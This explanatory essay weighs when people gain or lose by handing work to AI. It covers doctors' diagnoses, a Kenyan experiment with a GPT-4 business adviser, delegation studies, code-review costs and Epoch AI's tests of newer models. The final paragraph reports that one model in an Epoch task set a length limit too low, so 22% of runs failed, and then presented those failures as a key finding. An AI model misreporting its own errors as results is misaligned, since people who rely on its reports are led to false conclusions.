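A rule of always following the AI produces more correct diagnoses than the doctors' own judgement once the AI is right in about 65 or more of these cases. That may become common as models improve, and it would be wrong to dismiss the rule on principle. But even in the last row, the doctors had been catching about 13 of the AI's 20 mistakes, and under the rule they would catch none. If those 13 patients have dangerous conditions and most of the others have minor ones, the rule could do more harm than good despite producing more correct diagnoses.

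The calculation also assumes that doctors would judge advice equally well however accurate the model was. In practice, they may check its advice less as it improves, and so miss a larger share of its mistakes even as it makes fewer.

To reduce both kinds of error at once, doctors need information that helps them tell whether the AI's advice is good in a particular case. For example, the radiologist who estimated 10% could find out which part of the X-ray the AI's prediction depends on. They can keep their estimate if it is the shadow they have already explained, but should look again if it is a spot they overlooked.

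## Kenyan business owners who chose what to ask an AI adviser

The doctors and the BCG consultants worked on cases that researchers had set, but business owners also have to decide which problems to ask an AI about and which of its suggestions to act on. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science* by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment that left both choices to small-business owners in Kenya and measured the effect on their revenue and profit.

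The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The owners were 26 years old on average, and just over half had finished college. About two-thirds sold food, clothing or farm products. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to $340 near the top, as Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier working paper.

The study randomly assigned 322 of the owners to get a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other 318 to get links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a placebo, and almost no one mentioned them when describing changes to their business.

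The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money and to answer each question with three to five practical strategies. Owners could type a number to read more about a strategy, or ask something new. The researchers warned owners that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

About 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% had never used such a tool, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Owners in the control group could also have asked ChatGPT for advice. If many did, the experiment partly compares a tailored adviser with a general one, and probably understates the effect of AI advice compared with none.

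### Revenue and profit

The researchers surveyed the owners seven times between May and November 2023, three times before the adviser became available and four times in the roughly two and a half months after. In each survey, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past 7 days and the past 30 days. The researchers capped extreme values, put the four figures on a common scale and averaged them into one index, where one unit equals one standard deviation in the control group. About 97% of the owners completed all seven surveys.

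Before the experiment, the researchers planned to split the sample at the median of this index. They call owners above the median high performers and owners below it low performers.

| | Effect in the published version | *p*-value, corrected for several tests | Effect in the 2024 working paper (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | No clear effect | 0.32 | +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16) |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
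| High performers | Over 15% better | 0.09 | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.38) |

The estimated effects on high and low performers were opposite and largely cancelled out. The evidence for low performers' loss is stronger than that for high performers' gain, because high performers' results vary much more. The researchers accordingly wrote in the published abstract that high performers "may have benefited", but they reported the 15% gain without that qualification in their article for managers.

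Low performers could easily have missed the harm. Average monthly profit in the control group rose by 28% over the study. If a low performer's profit would have risen by the same amount without the adviser, but bad advice reduced that profit by 10%, they would still have seen an increase of about 15%. Low performers sent the adviser an average of 18.7 messages, compared with 15.5 from high performers, so they hadn't given up on it. The researchers don't report how owners thought the adviser had affected their profits, so the experiment can't measure the difference between the perceived and actual effects.

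### Questions, advice and choices

The low performers might have asked worse questions, received worse advice or chosen worse suggestions to follow. Otis and colleagues looked for evidence of each in the WhatsApp records and in what owners wrote about changes to their businesses.

High and low performers asked similar questions. The median owner in each group sent eight or nine messages, with questions about 14 words long. When the researchers sorted the questions into ten topics, such as finance, farming and finding customers, the two groups had similar interests. In the 2024 version, a program trained to guess from the messages whether an owner was a high or low performer was right 49% of the time, no better than always guessing the larger group. The interval around that figure ran from 42% to 58%, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

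Owners in both groups also received similar advice, with a median of 15 suggestions in replies of the same length on similar topics. GPT-4's only information about a business was what its owner typed, so similar questions would tend to produce similar answers.

Low and high performers both acted on some of the advice. Words from the adviser's replies were more likely to appear in an owner's account of recent changes, even after the researchers controlled for the words in that owner's questions. Low performers with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising 12 percentage points more often than those in the control group, while high performers with the adviser mentioned them slightly less often than high performers without it. High performers with the adviser also used about 21% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which the researchers take as a sign of changes made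 to fit a particular business. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé, and another found a source of power for blackouts.

Two conversations that the researchers published in full may illustrate this. A milk seller among the low performers had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. GPT-4 suggested loyalty points, bulk discounts and "buy one get one free" offers, among other things. The seller later asked what else to sell, tried yoghurt and reported that it hadn't worked, and GPT-4 then gave another list, starting with cheese.

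A high-performing owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus objected to the AI's suggestions. The owner said that unusual dishes would cost more to make, that customers didn't have much money, and that feedback from passing travellers might not reflect what regular customers wanted. The owner tried one special meal, got fair returns and only then asked about replacing the whole menu. The researchers chose these two cases, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

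### One discount in two shops

Whether a discount is good advice depends on how much the owner earns on each sale. If *m* is the profit per sale and *d* is the discount, the owner needs sales to grow by at least

$$\frac{m}{m-d} - 1$$

to avoid losing money. In this invented example, a milk seller and a cybercafé both charge 60 shillings and follow the same suggestion to cut prices by 10%. In both shops, sales rise from 100 a day to 130.

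| | Milk seller | Cybercafé |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each sale | 50 shillings | 10 shillings |
| Profit per sale before the discount | 10 shillings | 50 shillings |
| Profit per sale after the discount | 4 shillings | 44 shillings |
| Growth in sales needed to break even | 150% | 14% |
| Daily profit before the discount | 1,000 shillings | 5,000 shillings |
| Daily profit after the discount | 520 shillings | 5,720 shillings |

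The discount cuts the milk seller's profit almost in half and raises the cybercafé's by 14%. Revenue rises by 17% in both shops, so a milk seller who looked only at the day's takings would think the discount was a success. GPT-4 could have calculated the fall in profit if the seller had given it the cost of a litre, but it had no other way to get that figure.

### How much the discounts explain

Discounts and advertising probably caused only part of the low performers' loss. About 12 in every 100 low performers mentioned them only because of the adviser. To account for the whole average loss of nearly 10%, those 12 would each have had to lose about 80% of their revenue and profit. Even if the true number were 22, the upper end of the confidence interval, each would have had to lose more than 40%. But some owners who would have offered discounts anyway may have offered deeper ones on GPT-4's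 advice, which the researchers' measure would not capture.

About 55% of high performers in the control group mentioned discounts and advertising, compared with 41% of low performers, so these tactics aren't a mark of a failing business either. The adviser raised the share among low performers to about 53%. The explanation therefore holds only if low performers used discounts where they did not fit, or used them badly, which word counts can't show. The count is also rough because it includes any use of "offer", such as "offering after sales service".

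The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results. In February 2024, Otis and colleagues attributed the low performers' losses to asking for help with harder tasks, but they dropped that account in the revision. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, remarks on how much the interpretation had changed. The current explanation has more evidence, but nobody randomly assigned owners to follow particular suggestions, so high performers may have chosen better, or they may have had the cash to stock a new product and the experience to sell it.

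### Testing the split

The researchers compared low performers who had the adviser with low performers who did not. Low scorers' tendency to recover by themselves is therefore not a problem here, though it complicates the BCG figures for weaker consultants.

The researchers had also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with others, but neither comparison showed a clear difference. The difference by past performance remains statistically significant after correcting for all three tests (*p* = 0.03).

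Self-reported profit is a noisy measure. Before the experiment, the owners reported average revenue of 12,862 shillings for the past 7 days, which is equivalent to about 55,000 over 30 days. But their reported revenue for the past 30 days averaged only 41,000. These errors make the estimates less precise, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups.

The adviser could still have changed how owners reported their results. An owner who starts recording every expense because GPT-4 suggested it will report less profit even if the business hasn't changed. But this can't easily explain why revenue also fell, and the researchers found no clear change in management practices, which included record keeping. Grateful owners might also exaggerate their success, which could inflate the high performers' gain but wouldn't explain the low performers' loss.

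The result depends on the scale. The index uses amounts in shillings, so large businesses count for more. The researchers had also planned a version based on something close to a logarithm, which gave weaker results. They set it aside because it gives enormous weight to owners who report zero, which is a good reason. A difference in size alone could not turn a gain into a loss, but the estimates have shrunk between versions of the paper. The high performers' gain was just over 20% in an early abstract by Otis and colleagues, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 working paper to a little over 0.20 in the journal.

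Later studies resemble this experiment but do not repeat it. Klinger reports that a forthcoming trial by Nicholas Otis, with similar owners and a differently designed adviser, had "quite different" results, but gives no figures. David Holtz, another of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found little statistical evidence that AI affected small and large online sellers differently, though it tested AI tools on a retail platform rather than an adviser.

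*Mapping AI into Production* tests whether firms can learn where to use AI. Among 515 fast-growing startups, those given information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it. Finding more uses helps a firm only if it can tell which ones are worth keeping.

Interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria suggest that some owners use AI where they are least able to judge its work. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a partner in a supplies business used it for a proposal in a field where they had "no deep experience or understanding". The partner believed they had contributed far more than many experienced people could. They may be right, but their inexperience makes them a poor judge of the proposal.

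### Why the weaker half gained at BCG and lost in Kenya

In the BCG experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the weaker consultants gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe task. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern among customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, who also had their tasks set for them. About 71% of the low performers found their AI assistant helpful, compared with 62% of the high performers, although these figures reflect opinions rather than measured gains.

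Otis and colleagues attribute the contrast to the range of advice. On a narrow task, GPT-4's suggestions tend to be nearly all useful or nearly all harmful, so it matters little which ones a person takes. When owners can ask about anything, they get a mix of good and bad suggestions, and owners with poor judgement may do worse than if they had received no advice.

The explanation fits both results, but the two experiments differ too much to confirm it. BCG's graders scored a few hours of writing, while the Kenyan surveys covered months of trading, which also depended on the weather, suppliers and competitors. Shop owners lost money on bad ideas, whereas a consultant with a bad idea for a shoe lost only a few points. Even low-scoring consultants had passed one of the most selective hiring processes in business, so "weaker" describes very different people in the two studies.

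The experiments show that AI doesn't always help the weakest most, since the same model had opposite effects on the weaker half in two settings. They can't show that freedom to choose caused the reversal, because every owner with the adviser had that freedom. Researchers could test this by giving some owners the open-ended adviser and others the same suggestions, minus any that an experienced trader judged unsuitable for the business. If low performers stopped losing money with the shorter list, their losses probably came from their choice of advice, and if they didn't, more likely from how they carried it out.

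## What the results imply for people who choose what to hand over

The low-performing business owners in Kenya, the BCG consultants on the clothing case and METR's programmers were all free to ignore the AI, yet each group did worse on average with it than without it. That is odd, because someone who can ignore a tool and tell when it helps should do no worse with it.

### Why optional AI should not hurt

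The argument rests on three assumptions about the worker:

1. They can do the task without AI whenever they like.
2. They can tell whether AI will improve the result.
3. They want the result that the researchers measure.

If all of these hold, the worker uses AI only where it improves the result, so access to it can't lower their average. Access did lower the average, so at least one assumption is false. Misjudgement would make the second one false, but there are other possible explanations.

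Some people prefer ease to speed. A programmer might choose to spend 71 minutes on a task instead of 60 if it is much less tiring, and that sensible choice would count as harm if only time were measured. A consultant might accept a slightly higher risk of error for less work. But METR's exit survey is evidence against this explanation for its programmers, because on average they reported a speedup.

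Others may use AI now to learn it for later. Suppose a programmer loses 11 minutes on each of ten tasks while learning a tool, then saves 5 minutes on every later one. They recover the lost time after another 22 tasks, so the practice was worth it. This could explain part of METR's slowdown, but not why the developers thought they were faster. It also doesn't explain the consultants' behavior well, because they could have practised with GPT-4 without submitting its wrong recommendation.

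Hourly pay can't explain all three results, because the consultants' bonuses depended on quality and the Kenyan owners were risking their own money.

Pressure to use AI undermines the first assumption, and it may have played a part at BCG and in METR's trial. In an ordinary company where managers track AI use, an employee may know that the tool is slowing them down and use it anyway. Training that employee to judge AI better would not help, because their manager would still reward them for using it.

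The argument also assumes that trying AI to find out whether it helps does no harm. A programmer loses time on every failed attempt, however good their judgement is. A consultant who reads a persuasive wrong answer may find it harder to see the right one afterwards. So even perceptive workers can lose a little from having AI, although they should notice when their attempts keep failing and make fewer of them.

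Misjudgement remains the best explanation for METR's result and, on less direct evidence, for BCG's. In Kenya, owners may also have carried out good advice badly. These results don't mean that people should stop choosing what to hand over, because even poor judgement can be better than handing over everything.

### When choosing beats handing over everything

Suppose that a share *q* of a worker's tasks lies outside the frontier. Handing over a task inside the frontier gains *g* compared with doing it by hand, and handing over one outside it loses *l*. The worker withholds a fraction *h* of the tasks outside the frontier and, by mistake, a fraction *f* of those inside it. The average results per task are

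$$\text{handing over everything} = (1-q)\,g - q\,l,$$

$$\text{choosing} = (1-q)(1-f)\,g - q\,(1-h)\,l.$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that choosing is better only if

$$q\,h\,l > (1-q)\,f\,g.$$

The left side is the loss the worker avoids by withholding tasks where AI would hurt their work, and the right side is the gain they give up by withholding tasks where it would help.

For example, a worker might have 100 tasks, 10 of them outside the frontier (*q* = 0.1). A good handover saves an hour (*g* = 1), and a bad one loses four hours because someone has to find the mistake and redo the work (*l* = 4). The worker wrongly keeps a tenth of the tasks AI would have done well (*f* = 0.1).

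| What the worker does | Good handovers | Bad handovers | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over everything | 90 | 10 | 0.50 hours |
| Chooses, withholding half of the bad tasks (*h* = 0.5) | 81 | 5 | 0.61 hours |
| Chooses, withholding a fifth of the bad tasks (*h* = 0.2) | 81 | 8 | 0.49 hours |
| Hands over nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |

The worker who withholds only two of the ten bad tasks would do slightly better by not choosing at all. They would need to withhold 22.5% of the bad tasks to break even.

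Rearranging the condition shows what kind of judgement the worker needs:

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{(1-q)\,g}{q\,l} = \frac{0.9}{0.4} = 2.25.$$

People who choose what to hand over gain more than they would by handing over everything only if they are more than 2.25 times as likely to withhold a task where AI hurts as one where it helps. Withholding a fifth of tasks at random gives a ratio of 1 and lowers the average gain from 0.50 to 0.40 hours. The physicians who answered questions with and without a language model rejected its wrong advice about 1.8 times as often as its right advice. A worker who withheld tasks at that ratio would fall below the 2.25 threshold, though judging a finished answer is different from deciding whether to ask for one.

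Sometimes the best choice is to hand over nothing. Handing over everything is better only if *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), which is 20% in this example. An MIT study reported by Fortune (2026) found that AI output was usable without edits on roughly 65% of work tasks in late 2025. If the other 35% were all outside the frontier, handing over everything would lose 45 minutes per task, and even the worker who withholds half of the bad tasks would lose about 7 minutes. The real *q* must be lower than 35%, because a draft that needs some editing can still save time.

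The rule leaves out the time spent deciding and treats all losses as equal. A worker who withholds nine tasks where AI would do little harm, but hands over a tenth where it ruins the project, still has *h* = 0.9. Checking the output also matters, because a worker who spots a mistake early loses less than four hours.

Most people don't know their own *h* and *f*. METR's programmers could predict how long tasks would take but not how AI would change those times, and the reanalysis of METR's repeat trial gives only weak evidence that programmers expect AI to help most on the tasks where it does. Experiments on the choice of what to hand over test this more directly.

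### People who could pass a task to an AI

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, asked online workers to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, they picked one of ten categories with the help of example pictures. Some workers could instead pass the photograph to a Google image classifier. They did not see its answer but earned five cents if it was correct, the same as for a correct answer of their own. The researchers had told them how accurate the classifier was.

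| Who classified the photographs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could pass photographs to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone (*p* = 0.12), and they would have done better by handing over everything. The AI gained ten points by following a simple rule for delegating to people. It estimated its chance of classifying each photograph correctly, and a person classified the photograph if that estimate was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy.

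People didn't need to know anything about the AI to delegate well. If they had handed over exactly the photographs they would have got wrong, their average accuracy would have been 89.9%. They fell far short of this mostly because of the photographs that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly. Among these hard photographs, people were no more likely to hand over the hardest than the easiest. But they tended to hand over the ones they felt least sure about, so they were not refusing to use the AI.

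Fügener and colleagues then tried to improve the choices. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. The researchers advised another group to hand over everything they rated below 4, and in the last group this happened automatically.

| | Photographs passed to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
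| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule led people to hand over 21 more of every 100 photographs, but they got only about two more right. Even enforcing the rule did no better than using the AI alone.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know. That seems too strong, because people in the first group knew quite a lot about their own accuracy. For the photographs they kept, they were right 43% of the time when they were least certain and 87% when they were most certain. People and the AI also tended to struggle with the same photographs. Judging from the published averages, the AI got right only about 64% of the photographs a person would have got wrong, compared with 82% of the others. People who hand over the work they find hardest are therefore likely to hand over some of what the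 AI finds hardest too.

The participants were online workers sorting photographs, and the 87% comes from combining the AI's answers afterwards with those of people who had classified every photograph. People who received only the difficult photographs, day after day, might do worse. The decision is also different for experts. METR's programmers could finish nearly all of their tasks alone, so knowing their own limits would not have helped them recognize when AI was slower.

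#### Generalising from one answer to the next

According to *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), handing over a task makes sense when people believe AI can do it more effectively or efficiently than they can. They therefore have to judge the AI's ability as well as their own, and they usually judge the AI by the few answers they have seen.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's performance on one question to predict its performance on another. A participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 standard tests of language models, in subjects from law to arithmetic.

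For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they often followed rules that work well for judging other people. A person who can apply a formula from economics can probably do simple sums, and someone who can follow players' positions in an account of a football match can do it again with the positions changed. But the model Llama-2 70B got the economics question right and the sum wrong. It also tracked the players correctly once, then failed on an almost identical question.

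A more capable model can therefore produce worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and then get wrong answers on single-variable problems they would never have given to the first.

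The researchers tested whether this happens with real models by training a small program to imitate people's revisions and comparing its predictions with the answers of eight models. Their score rises with confidence in right answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones. It can give wrong answers more weight, to represent users who hand over a question only if they are very sure of the model.

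| | User hands over above 50% confidence | Above 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best when mistakes do little harm and worst when they are extremely harmful. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

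Under the decision rule, a worker should hand over a task if they think the chance of success is above *l*/(*g* + *l*), so a 99% threshold means that a bad handover loses 99 times what a good one gains. At 90%, where the loss is nine times the gain, GPT-4 still did best. The reversal is also tiny, a difference of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it may be due to chance.

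The scores are more worrying than the ranking. Someone who said 50% for every question would score 0.5 in every column. The predicted human beliefs barely beat that for GPT-4 when mistakes carried a small penalty, and did worse than that for every model when the penalty was large. But the participants had seen only one answer from a model they could not identify. A professional who uses the same model every day has seen thousands of answers, though usually without reliable feedback on whether each one was right.

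### Costs that fall on other people

A worker who correctly judged AI's effect on their own time could still choose badly for their team. In programming, for example, the author doesn't experience the time a colleague spends reviewing the code.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, reviews and meetings. Because firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes in work at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it.

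After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished work items rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out one of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

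The researchers used a program to predict how long each item would take an engineer and found no sign that engineers with AI took on bigger items. If they had, the same number of items would represent more work. A more serious weakness is that firms chose when to adopt AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took. That is plausible, but assigning the timing at random would have been better. These figures come from the August 2026 version of the paper. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update with 655 firms and data up to August 2026.

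Review time changes the decision rule. Suppose each handover in the earlier example takes a reviewer an extra 12 minutes (0.2 hours), whether or not the AI did the task well. For the team, a good handover then saves 0.8 hours and a bad one loses 4.2 hours.

| What the worker does | Gain the worker sees | Gain for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over everything | 0.50 hours | 0.30 hours |
| Chooses, withholding half of the bad tasks | 0.61 hours | 0.44 hours |
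| Chooses, withholding a fifth of the bad tasks | 0.49 hours | 0.31 hours |

The team loses up to two-fifths of the gain that the worker sees. The top and bottom rows also narrowly switch order. A worker with poor judgement would conclude from their own hours that they should hand over everything, but the team does slightly better if they hold some tasks back.

Another study found that the gains from AI also shrank between writing code and releasing it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), developers with AI increased their coding activity by up to 180% but started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

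Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, blame human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula shows how strong that limit is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

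$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If *A* and *H* both start at 1 and *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if *A* grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The example assumes equal weights, but it shows how a programmer could be right about a huge gain in their own coding while the company gets little more software.

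### What might improve the choice

Warnings and training have not worked well so far. Neither BCG's prompting overview nor 20 hours of AI training for doctors prevented wrong answers. Other remedies would give people evidence about their own work.

#### Feedback

In a study they added to a later version of their paper, Fügener and colleagues gave 141 people feedback after every photograph, showing them their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. These people handed over 12.4% of the photographs, and 54.4% of the final answers were correct. Without feedback, the figures were 12.0% and 53.4%.

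The result is discouraging, because hardly any real job offers such quick and complete feedback. But the experiment was not a strong test of whether feedback helps. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about five points either way. Both groups also did much worse than the people in the earlier experiments, and half of the participants handed over at most one or two photographs, so there were few choices for feedback to improve.

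#### Timing random tasks with and without AI

A worker can copy METR's method by flipping a coin before some of their own tasks. The difficulty is that task times vary so much. In METR's first trial, the interval around the 19% slowdown implies that times still varied by a factor of nearly two in either direction after adjusting for the developers' forecasts. If one person's tasks vary as much, these are the numbers of tasks they would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

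| True change in time taken with AI | Tasks needed, half of them without AI |
|---|---|
| −50% | About 25 |
| −20% | About 240 |
| +19% | About 400 |

At two hours a task, 240 tasks take about 12 weeks of full-time work, and by then the worker may have a new AI model. Timing tasks is therefore a practical way to check whether AI halves the time for a common kind of task, but a poor way for one person to detect a modest effect. Ten colleagues could do 24 tasks each and pool the results, but they would learn only the average effect for the team, not the effect for each member.

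People who dislike working without AI can randomly assign only a fifth of their tasks to be done by hand. To detect a 20% time saving, they would then need about 375 tasks instead of the 240 needed with an even split, but they would do only 75 by hand instead of 120. They should include tasks on which they feel sure AI will help, because withheld tasks distorted METR's repeat trial. They should also record reviewers' time, which METR's measure left out.

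METR did not test whether people who learn the result make better choices afterwards, so the only argument for this remedy is that it produces good evidence.

#### Rules based on measured results

A rule replaces the worker's own decision about whether to hand over a given kind of task. The AI in Fügener and colleagues' experiment followed such a rule and got the best results in the study. The exact threshold mattered little, because accuracy stayed above 84% for any threshold between 65% and 81%. This kind of rule also worked when the researchers blurred the photographs. The AI's own accuracy fell to 54%, but people and AI together reached about 63% with the best threshold.

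That rule depended on a score that tracked how often the classifier was right. At BCG, GPT-4 produced confident arguments for its wrong answers, so a chatbot's assurances can't simply replace such a score. Chatbot users can instead base a rule on how often the output for a type of task has been good enough.

The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task.

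The number of successes needed before adopting a rule depends on the cost of failure. If *n* outputs in a row have been good, the failure rate is probably below *x*, at 95% confidence, once

$$(1-x)^n \le 0.05.$$

If a bad handover does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the failure rate has to stay below 20%, and 14 good outputs in a row are enough to show that it does. If the harm is 19 times as large, the failure rate has to stay below 5%, and the worker needs 59 good outputs in a row. Both figures assume that the tasks tested resemble those to come and that someone competent checked every output. The worker has to start counting again with a new model or a new kind of chart. Epoch AI therefore recommends choosing tasks that people do regularly and retesting AI on them as it improves.

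Rules are the best supported of these remedies, but the evidence comes from sorting photographs and from one organisation's experience with charts. Rules also suit repetitive work best, because a consultant who sees a case like Kleding once a year would need 14 years to collect 14 results.

### If better models leave little to withhold

As models improve, fewer tasks lie outside the frontier, and a worker who still withholds a tenth of the tasks inside it loses more than they gain by withholding. The decision rule supports this argument. The table changes only how common tasks outside the frontier are and keeps the other earlier values, including a worker who correctly withholds half of those tasks.

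| Share of tasks outside the frontier | Hand over everything | Choose | Cost of a bad handover above which choosing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 hours | 0.61 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 5% | 0.75 hours | 0.76 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 2% | 0.90 hours | 0.84 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 1% | 0.95 hours | 0.87 hours | 19.8 hours |

If 5% of handovers go badly, choosing which tasks to hand over makes almost no difference. At 2%, workers would do better to hand over everything, unless a bad handover loses them nearly ten hours. People who learned to be careful with GPT-4 could now be losing more by being cautious than by trusting AI when they shouldn't.

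Models are getting better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and have become harder to measure. Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the idea of the jagged frontier, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. On its first attempt, the model wrote six working games for a tiny keyboard, although there are no public instructions for writing games for it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer.

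Mollick also found that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe, because they are no longer simple errors. He asked the model to recreate a difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It noticed none of these problems itself, but fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. Mollick therefore lost little by handing over the work, but someone who couldn't spot the problems might lose much more.

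Epoch AI's tests on its own work are the best available check on how much the range of tasks where AI hurts work has shrunk, because the graders held AI to the standard they expect of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help. The top models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

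Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A user who relied on that index would have expected them to do about equally well.

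The November results are evidence against handing over whole tasks at Epoch and accepting the output as is. They don't show that AI made the work worse. A report that meets 82% of the requirements may still save its author a day after corrections, which would put the task inside the frontier for someone who uses the output as a draft. The sample is small and comes from an organisation that mostly does research. In many routine office jobs, the share of harmful tasks could already be low enough that withholding work from AI is the worse mistake.

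The harm a failure does also depends on whether anyone notices it. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An ugly chart wastes a few minutes because its author sees the fault at once, but a false finding could send a team in the wrong direction for months. A researcher could reasonably hand over every chart and still check the empty runs before believing the conclusion.
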